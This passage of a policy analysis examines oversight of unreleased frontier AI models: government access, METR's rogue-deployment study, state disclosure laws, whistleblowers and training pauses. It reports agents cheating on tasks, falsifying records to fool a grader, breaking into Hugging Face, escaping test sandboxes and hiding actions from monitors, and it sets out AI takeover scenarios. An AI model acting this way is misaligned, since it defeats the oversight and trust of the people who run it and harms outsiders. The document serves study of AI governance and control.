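A government that receives a model promptly may still be unable to use it for defence, because testers measure what the model can do and then return it. If a repair takes 75 days, as in the earlier cyber defence example, a 30-day review ends long before the first repair is ready.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June goes further than the order. It directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lasting access is much closer to what a balance of power requires, because officials could build the models into their defences and rehearse with them. But it depends on labs offering their best models, and on money. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had made no specific request for funds for the new clearing house meant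 to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

Pre-release testing does provide knowledge of the strongest systems. People outside the labs can say how much better one model is than another at attacking a network only because AISI and CAISI publish results. This matters because a hospital or a foreign ministry can't prepare for an ability it hasn't heard about. The American framework may add less to public knowledge, since its benchmark is classified and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

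### Governments without access

In the spring of 2026 few governments outside the United States had access to Mythos Preview. Just Security reported that European allies had been left out and were asking why a private American company should make decisions that affected their national security. The US administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access in June.

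Access granted by an American company under American law can end overnight, as it did with the directive of 12 June. When the US government relaxed the directive, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. In August, Axios could not determine whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework.

Just Security saw three options for these allies: build their own frontier models, hedge between American and Chinese models, or make a deal with Washington. Building their own would be slow and expensive. Open-weight models are the easiest fallback, since a government can run them on its own computers and nobody can withdraw them. But AISI estimated that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. China and Russia had no prospect of early access to Mythos. Just Security expected this to make Chinese labs race harder and copy American models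 more, but also to give Beijing more reason to negotiate over AI security.

### A government that shares the leader's model

Early access to the leading lab's model could help a government resist a seizure of power or carry one out. If the lab's AI escapes control or its executives attempt a coup, officials with the same model would be among the most useful in resisting. If the officials themselves are seizing power, their access makes them harder for everyone else to stop.

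The order is better suited to the danger from labs. It gives the government a say in which companies get early access but, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out, sets no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He had a recent example in the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the safeguards on its models in classified systems. The label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology.

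A secret threshold, chosen by an intelligence agency and applied by unnamed officials, would make misuse of a model hard to spot, though none of this is evidence that officials have misused one. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give the work to a civilian-led body, argued that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". Giving the same model to several institutions that don't answer to one another would help more than moving it between agencies under the same president. AISI's access already does this to a small extent, since British testers answer to a different government.

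### METR's study of four labs

In the spring of 2026, METR tried to study internal models without waiting for their release. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR led the work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part and helped METR learn how they used unreleased models. David Rein, a METR researcher, also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company would cope if Claude were hostile. When METR published the report in May, Wiblin (2026) called it the first systematic study of its kind.

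METR examined whether agents working inside the labs had the means, motive and opportunity to begin a "rogue deployment", in which an agent runs AI for purposes that the company hasn't approved. It concluded that they could start small ones at all four companies. The motive was mundane, since training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task and extra computing power helps them do so. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts, although companies report much lower rates in ordinary use.

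The agents weren't yet good enough to do serious damage. They did well when they could make many small attempts and get quick feedback, but they planned badly and made errors of judgement that a competent person would probably have avoided.

This is better evidence about internal use than any pre-release test can provide, but it has limits. The four companies volunteered, and only Anthropic took in a tester, so METR probably knew less about the other three. The study did not include xAI or the Chinese labs, and METR did not say whether it examined Mythos Preview.

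The reassuring half of the result was soon out of date. Within two months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were in a hacking test with their safeguards off, so they were not a fair sample of the agents METR had studied, but they did far more damage than the spring results suggested. METR planned to repeat the exercise about every six months. OpenAI released three flagships between 9 July and 17 November 2026, so two or three new generations could arrive between studies.

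### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator who works inside a lab all year would not have this problem. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The documented examples so far are METR's visits to OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic, from August to October. Both visits began before the pledge. It is unclear whether either lab has since given an outsider a permanent place.

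METR's visit to Anthropic is the best guide to what a permanent evaluator might achieve, since METR learned of three unreleased models there and publicly disagreed with part of the company's risk report. No government body is known to have done as much under a release-based scheme. But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An embedded evaluator who sees something alarming needs to be able to tell a government or the public without the lab's consent, and to know that the lab can't end the arrangement in response. Chan's remark about staying on the labs' good side applies as much to an evaluator working inside the lab as to one with a capped connection. Only a legal right of entry, which a lab's promise can't create, would remove that pressure.

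## Would mandatory disclosure of unreleased models help?

A law can require a lab to report on models that it would not disclose voluntarily. California has had such a law since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. These laws could help most with models that a lab never plans to sell, since outsiders might otherwise never hear about them. But the reports on internal use go to a few state officials who must keep them confidential, so rival labs and cyber defenders learn almost nothing from them. The laws may also miss some of the strongest models.

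### What the laws require

The first American reporting rule was federal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The state laws use the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 made federal review voluntary. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

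California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When such a developer gives a new model to outsiders, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. A lab that keeps a model to itself owes no such report, but two other duties cover internal use:

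- It must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from using its models internally.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

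New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York is stricter about deadlines, because a lab needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

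Illinois is the first state to require outside safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Labs must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries on internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The agency and the attorney general enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it.

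Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that when signatories report on a model, they must describe how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report is due before the model goes on the market, so a model that never goes on the market may never have one.

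| Law | In force | Who receives reports on internal use | Deadline for serious incidents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency management agency | 72 hours | – |
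| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025 for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A dash means the sources above do not give an amount. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California's main duties cover. Under the EU's rule, a company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

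### Which models the laws can miss

All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, often far fewer. Unless his figure leaves out training that the laws count, the laws did not cover several of the strongest models in the world. They might not cover a highly capable unreleased model either.

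Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover more models, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. California could fix this early, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

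Another gap in New York's act is that it applies only to models that a lab develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring conclude that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That reading is reasonable for released models, but an unreleased model has no customers. The act would cover one only if the lab built or ran it partly in New York, for example by letting staff in an office there use it.

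Even a covered model might not appear separately in the summaries. California and New York don't require a lab to list its internal models or compare them with its public ones. A lab has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and it largely decides how often to make them. In November 2026, METR revealed that Anthropic had three recent unreleased models. A lawful summary could have covered all three in one paragraph about internal use without mentioning how many there were.

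The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out the main danger in the literature on AI-enabled coups. Its list of harms doesn't include seizing political power, and the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a chief executive used the newest model to plan a takeover, the lab would have to mention that risk only if the plan also involved one of the listed harms.

### Does "deploy" include internal use?

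Other laws might reach internal models without mentioning them, if using a model inside the company counts as deploying it. In 2025 Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release:

- Three bills in the US Congress and one in Vermont count an organisation that operates an AI system for itself as a deployer.
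- Several state texts, including Colorado's AI Act, define deploying a system simply as using it.
- The EU's AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use".

Stix and colleagues presented this as a possible reading and did not recommend that courts adopt it. It is a weak basis for regulating labs because only three of the 18 texts they listed in support were law at the time, and some were about quite different harms. Washington's bill, for example, would have banned discrimination by automated decision tools. Stix and colleagues point out that it could have covered a lab that used its AI to assign tasks to its engineers, but it would not have required the lab to disclose that the AI was good at hacking.

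The European reading has its own difficulty, because the definition of "putting into service" covers AI systems, while the Act's duties for the most capable models depend on placing a model on the market. The Act also exempts research and development before that point, though Stix and colleagues argue that their reading is consistent with the exemption.

California, New York and Illinois define deploying a model narrowly, as making it available to a third party, and cover internal use in separate clauses. This is much clearer than stretching the definition to include internal use, but it means labs don't have to publish a transparency report, the most informative public document, for models they don't release.

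### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs answer 15 questions about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of the models they use internally. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the lab's core systems, whether or not customers can also use it. Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports to a section in release documents, because release documents would leave out internal work unrelated to the released model.

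They suggest that labs publish a general account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators, but they leave the exact division to the labs for now. To see what it might look like, suppose that a lab finishes a model in March, gives it to its researchers and has no plans to release it. The model is far better at hacking than anything the lab sells. It works for two days at a time without human direction and writes much of the code that will train its successor, and people check 40 per cent of that code. Following the authors' suggestions as closely as possible gives this result:

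| Question | What the public would learn | What only a regulator or trusted evaluator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| How is it related to the public models? | That it is a new model, after a short delay | The details, without delay |
| How do its abilities differ from theirs? | That it is much better at hacking | The test results |
| How much of the lab's internal computing does it use? | A rough trend | The actual amount |
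| What does it do, and how independently? | It writes code, helps with research and produces training data | Which parts of the training process it works on, and that it runs for two days alone |
| How much of its work on training code do people check? | Probably nothing | 40 per cent, and how they check it |
| What safeguards are there? | That the lab monitors the model and has tested the monitors | How the monitors work and what got past them |
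| Who can use it? | The general rules | Roughly how many people, and how senior they are |

The public would know that the model existed and which of its abilities to worry about, which is much more than the state laws guarantee. But only the regulator would learn the two most alarming facts, the model's independence and the unchecked code.

The authors recognise that labs may resist 15 questions, so they pick four to start with:

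1. What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

These four questions are sensible choices for detecting an AI that is going wrong, and labs already publish some of the answers. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview. But for the balance of power, the short list should also include who can use the model. A strong model poses a different danger when only five executives can use it than when 3,000 employees can, and the four answers would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

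### What could anyone do with the information?

Disclosure lets outsiders know about a model but not use it. Regulators are the main recipients, and they can do little in response to a worrying summary. California's law does not let the Office of Emergency Services halt internal use or demand a copy of the model. The attorney general can sue a lab that fails to file a report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework, but not one that truthfully reports something dangerous.

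California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but doesn't list the quarterly summaries among the documents they may share. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies, so a warning about a hacking model could reach the agencies that protect the state's computers. State officials don't answer to the president, so they could be a partial check if the White House and a lab are working together. But California's act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a federal law could preempt it.

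The summaries may also come late. If a company starts using a model at a random point in a three-month cycle, the next summary is about six weeks away on average. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, so officials would probably have learned little from a quarterly summary that they weren't about to hear anyway. The summaries matter much more for a model like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it and had no reason to announce it.

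Cyber defenders could use a public warning even without the model. In the earlier example, a repair is released on day 75, and half of the remaining users install it every 90 days. If attackers get a comparable model after seven months, 35 per cent of users are still exposed. If a warning persuaded users to install the repair twice as fast, only 12.5 per cent would be. A confidential summary wouldn't have this effect because it doesn't warn users. Even a public warning can't help with flaws that only the unreleased model can find, because nobody has written a repair for them.

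Rival labs would learn nothing from confidential summaries either. This avoids the risk that better information makes a race more dangerous, but it also means that rivals can't prepare for a model they don't know about. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors might speed up if they learned that a growing share of a lab's computing power was going to internal work. They suggest that labs report such a shift only to regulators or evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

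The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the rules on incidents, because California's law was already in force. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's agents didn't hurt anyone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents falsified records, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack. But the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and a lawyer could argue that a grader isn't a control. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law.

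A stricter deadline wouldn't have brought the news any sooner, because the deadline is counted from when the lab discovers the incident, and OpenAI announced its responsibility one day after it found out. Reports under California's law also go to state officials, not victims, so the law would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

### Theft, trade secrets and cost

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help people steal a model or get past its safeguards. A thief who learns that a lab has an exceptional hacking model has more reason to break in, and a state office with reports from every major lab would also be an attractive target. A public description of the safeguards could help outside attackers evade them, and Charnock and colleagues add that it could help a misaligned AI do the same.

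They reply that labs can usually describe the methods that shape a model's behaviour safely, but should describe specific monitors only over secure channels. Auditors in other industries already handle confidential documents this way. The state laws also restrict the summaries to people who need to know, and let labs redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. These precautions seem adequate for the short summaries the laws now require. But a regulator that wanted the full list of attacks that got past a lab's monitors would need much better security than state agencies usually have.

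The risk of helping competitors is a smaller concern. A report could reveal a new training run long before release, or show where in its research a lab uses AI. Charnock and colleagues would let labs delay some public details and give rounded figures. The labs' own behaviour suggests that they can accept more openness than this proposal requires. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published training scores that included unreleased models, without being required to. However, they chose what to publish and when, and a legal duty would remove that choice.

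Cost is the weakest objection, at least for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come when a lab first lists all its internal models, though they didn't estimate the time or staff required. Testing is harder because the most useful benchmarks for AI research are expensive to run reliably, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab whose risks haven't changed could mostly reaffirm its last report. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the Illinois bill, calls such reporting "the baseline of accountability we already expect from every other high-impact industry" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*).

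One fair objection is that labs update their internal models continually, so a duty to file an extra report after every significant change could mean constant paperwork. The authors admit that this might lead labs to rush their reports or leave things out. Reporting on a fixed quarterly date avoids the problem, but it makes the information older.

### What a lab could leave out

The state laws let each lab define which capabilities count as dangerous and write the framework it must then obey. A lab that sets a high threshold, or describes its safeguards vaguely, has less to report and fewer ways to break the law. The main restraint is that the framework is public, and a lab that changes it in an important way must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then see that a threshold has moved, but not whether an unreleased model has crossed it.

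A duty to report findings also gives a lab a reason not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing METR. The risk is greater under a law that requires a summary only of "any assessment" the lab has made. New York's regulator can write further rules, and the most valuable might be one requiring every lab to run a minimum set of tests on its strongest internal model.

Labs could also simply omit things. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't verify a report without access to the models, but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement leaves a written record that may come back to haunt them. This is more convincing for false statements than for omissions, since nobody will ask about a model they have never heard of. In purely financial terms, hiding something pays if

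$$B > dF,$$

where $B$ is the benefit of hiding it, $d$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the fine. With a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, anything worth more than $100,000 to the lab is worth hiding. The threat of a $600 million European fine raises that figure to $60 million. Most companies also care about their reputations and about staying on good terms with the government, so the real deterrent is stronger than the American fines alone.

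Illinois's audit requirement is the only part of the state laws that directly addresses omission. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires a lab to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

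These rules are good but limited. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, and can forbid note-taking. The auditor's main task is to check that the lab has complied with the law, which largely means following a framework the lab wrote for itself. The auditor doesn't have to test what the strongest internal model can do. The audit duty also begins only on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. If OpenAI kept up its release pace from July to November 2026, it would launch about five more flagships in 2027.

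### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose what a report leaves out. California's law protects those who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act that the lab is creating a catastrophic risk or has broken the law. The lab can't punish them or use contracts to silence them. Large labs must also let employees submit warnings anonymously through an internal channel, update the person who submitted one every month, and share the warnings with directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a warning doesn't receive it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning.

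The act's whistleblower protection covers only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day and notices something alarming probably doesn't qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would protect a report of illegal conduct. The act doesn't protect employees who go to the press, so the more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios in November 2026 could not have relied on it.

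Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal reporting among the ways the Illinois law goes beyond those of the other two states. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there must rely on other laws.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. If each person who knows about a dangerous use of a model has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person reports it is about 79 per cent when 30 people know and 23 per cent when five do. If stronger legal protection doubled each person's chance to 10 per cent, those figures would rise to 96 and 41 per cent. Even with good laws, a lab's leaders would probably keep their secret if they limited access to the newest model to a handful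 of trusted people.

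## Should labs release sooner or hold back internal use?

Disclosure laws let a few officials learn about unreleased models, but they don't shorten the time a lab has such a model to itself. People inside and outside the labs have proposed three responses: release models sooner, deliberately keep the best ones internal, or slow training and internal use as well. Slowing a lab's own use of its newest model looks best for the balance of power, because it shrinks the leader's advantage without giving attackers a new tool. But the delays labs had accepted by December 2026 were too short to make much difference.

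Let $t_U$ be the day a lab's researchers start using a new model and $t_R$ the day the public gets it. The researchers then have it to themselves for

$$t_R - t_U$$

days. The public waited at least four months for Claude Mythos Preview, so the table starts from 120 days. The other dates are illustrations.

| Policy | Researchers start | Public release | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Mythos Preview | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |
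| Release after a month | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Day 14 | Day 120 | 106 days |
| 60-day wait before research use | Day 60 | Day 120 | 60 days |
| Public release before research use | Day 30 | Day 30 | None |
| Internal use only | Day 0 | Never | No limit |

Holding back internal use shortens the period of exclusive use only if the release date stays the same. If a 60-day wait also delayed the release by 60 days, the researchers would still have the model to themselves for 120 days.

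### The case for releasing sooner

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes a newsletter called AI Futures Notes. In June 2026 one of its writers advised labs against delaying a public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

In the writer's simple story of AI takeover, a lab uses an AI internally to develop a more capable successor and then releases the successor, which takes over if it wants to and can. The writer thinks that testing the successor and holding it back until it is safe would be too late, even though the takeover happens after release, because the AI that did the research has already shaped the successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which is misaligned. By that December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, more than two years before its descendant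 kills off humanity.

Delaying release also gives society less time to understand each advance, keeps strong AI in fewer hands, and prevents outsiders from using it for safety research or for tools that help people reason and cooperate. The writer thinks that sharing a model with a few partners, as in Project Glasswing, leaves most of these problems unsolved.

The takeover part of this argument depends on AI doing most of the research, and in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research. The part about preparation already applies. Hugging Face could not prepare for OpenAI's research model because nobody outside OpenAI knew it existed.

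The writer takes misuse seriously as an objection to earlier release, but thinks the effect of delay changes with time. Delaying release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because early releases show people what the risks are and let more defenders prepare. Beyond that, delay is probably harmful. The worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents, in which case society's handling of the arrival of such AI would matter more than whether it had particular defences. The effect may also depend on the weapon. Biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but a lab can make its model refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting many defenders.

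The writer would have released Mythos Preview soon after training, because models at that level pose little risk of global catastrophe. Later events fit this view fairly well. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking AISI's simulated network, and the best-documented AI break-ins of the next few months came from labs' own tests. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and Glasswing's partners had by then spent weeks searching their software for flaws, so these events are weaker evidence that releasing Mythos Preview in February would have been safe.

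The writer's main worry about release is that it would help rivals' research, which would bring dangerous AI sooner and shrink the leader's lead. A smaller lead is good for the balance of power, since others then have comparable systems. But it is bad for anyone who hopes the leader will use its lead to be careful. The race model from the discussion of secrecy supports that concern, because closely matched teams cut the most corners in that model.

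### Should release come before research use?

The AI Futures Project goes further in a footnote to the post. It thinks the best policy for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research would be for labs to release them publicly before using them for research themselves. The leading lab would then have no period of exclusive research use.

One objection is that a lab learns whether a model is trustworthy by using it. The writer partly accepts this but would prefer that the model first be used where the stakes are lower than in AI research. A second objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. The writer replies that such a model may be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. METR made the related point in 2025 that someone can steal a model's weights once they exist, even if the lab stops selling or using the model.

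A model that can automate AI research is probably also very good at hacking, and perhaps at biology. A rule that labs must release each model as soon as their own staff get it would therefore require early release of the models that outsiders could misuse most. A lab that followed the rule alone would also give competitors its best research tool. If it blocked customers from using the model for AI research, competitors would gain much less, but the lab would keep much of its advantage. The rule seems workable only if it binds every leading lab and the safeguards against misuse hold.

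### Do safety laws make the gap worse?

The writer worries that several safety laws delay release without restricting internal use. The EU's AI Act sets requirements that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations must meet before they can go on the European market, and California and New York require a report on a model's risks before its release. The writer fears that making labs liable for harm would have the same effect, because a lab would hesitate to release a model but could still use it internally without hurting anyone.

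This worry is reasonable in principle, but the 2026 cases show little sign of it. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and the US government used export controls and a direct request to delay other models. California's law also covers internal use, though only weakly.

Events since the post have weakened the writer's point about liability. A few weeks after it appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which shows that internal use can harm outsiders, who could then sue. Amodei (2026) argued in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that complying with new AI laws should not protect a company from existing liability. If liability applied equally to tests, internal use and products, a lab would have much less reason to keep a model hidden rather than release it.

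The writer also concedes that delaying release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. Anthropic acted in roughly that order, holding back a release in April and some internal use in November. But the Hugging Face attack happened in between, and is a more likely cause of the November decision than the April delay.

### Keeping the gap wide for defenders

The opposite strategy is to widen the gap deliberately. Labs would never release a model more capable than those already public, and would give their best models to defenders, who would then have the largest possible advantage over attackers. The AI Futures post suggests this might be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term. It would take a lot of discipline and cost labs a lot of revenue. Society would also be less prepared if a much stronger model later became public all at once than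 if public models had improved gradually.

Labs have limited control over how long the defenders' lead lasts, because it ends when open-weight models catch up. Withholding models might lengthen it somewhat, since developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders' releases. But repairs already take up much of the time that early access gives defenders, and a longer lead helps only organisations that use it to make repairs.

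This strategy reduces misuse by outsiders but strengthens the leading lab. Selected defenders would depend on the lab for protection, and the only outsider that could keep the lab itself in check would be a rival with an equally good internal model.

### Keeping frontier models internal for good

Mills reported in November 2026 that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and never release them, and whether to train new ones. If the models stayed internal, outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Security already works this way, selling Mythos 5's findings without the model.

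Keeping a model inside the lab would prevent most misuse by customers but do little about the cheating and hidden reasoning that prompted the debate. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and a lab's own staff are the first people such a model could trick. Anthropic told her that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves", and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see risks in internal testing too. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was already restricted to internal use.

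The policy would also let the leader's advantage grow without limit. Suppose the best internal models are 5 points ahead of public ones on Epoch's index, and every leading lab stops releasing better models while its internal models keep improving by 14 points a year. After a year the gap would be 19 points, more than twice the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, and the public would have no way to know how large it was.

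A lab would find the policy hard to follow alone, because customers would switch to a competitor that still sold its best model. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described the industry to Axios as a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging". The leading labs might manage it if they all acted together. Elon Musk suggested something close to this in September. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The AI Futures post warns against that combination.

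That post argues that a lab probably could not keep a very powerful, misaligned AI internal for long anyway. The AI might appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Competition might also push the lab to release such a useful model, or someone might steal the weights and release them.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has already slowed its own training briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned training run to 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause delayed future models more than it delayed Astra.

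In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped running its most capable models internally as well as training them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting.

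This is decent evidence that a short pause can achieve something useful, although all the details come from OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had also found serious weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

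Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model by six weeks, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pushed back full internal deployment and paused the general release of new frontier models.

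Pauses this short barely change the balance between labs. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI's 11-day pause amounted to about 0.4 points of progress and Anthropic's six-week pause amounts to about 1.6, both small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. A lab can therefore pause alone for a few weeks without losing much ground. Anthropic's pause on releases could even widen the gap between its staff and the public if it lasts longer than the delay to internal use.

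### How long should a lab wait before using a new model?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing down. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how strong ones go wrong. By 2026, he wrote, AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making models trustworthy.

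His November essay proposed more specifically that, after training a model that advances the frontier, a lab should wait before using it to develop future models. He suggested that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic committed to 14 days as an experiment.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician and AI risk writer Häggström (2026) was scathing about the shorter wait of 14 days. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now judged that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Even if Claude took six more generations to reach a critical level, six such waits would add up to only 84 days.

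The real delay would probably be shorter still, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. They found these delays:

- a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days
- a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days, or about four months

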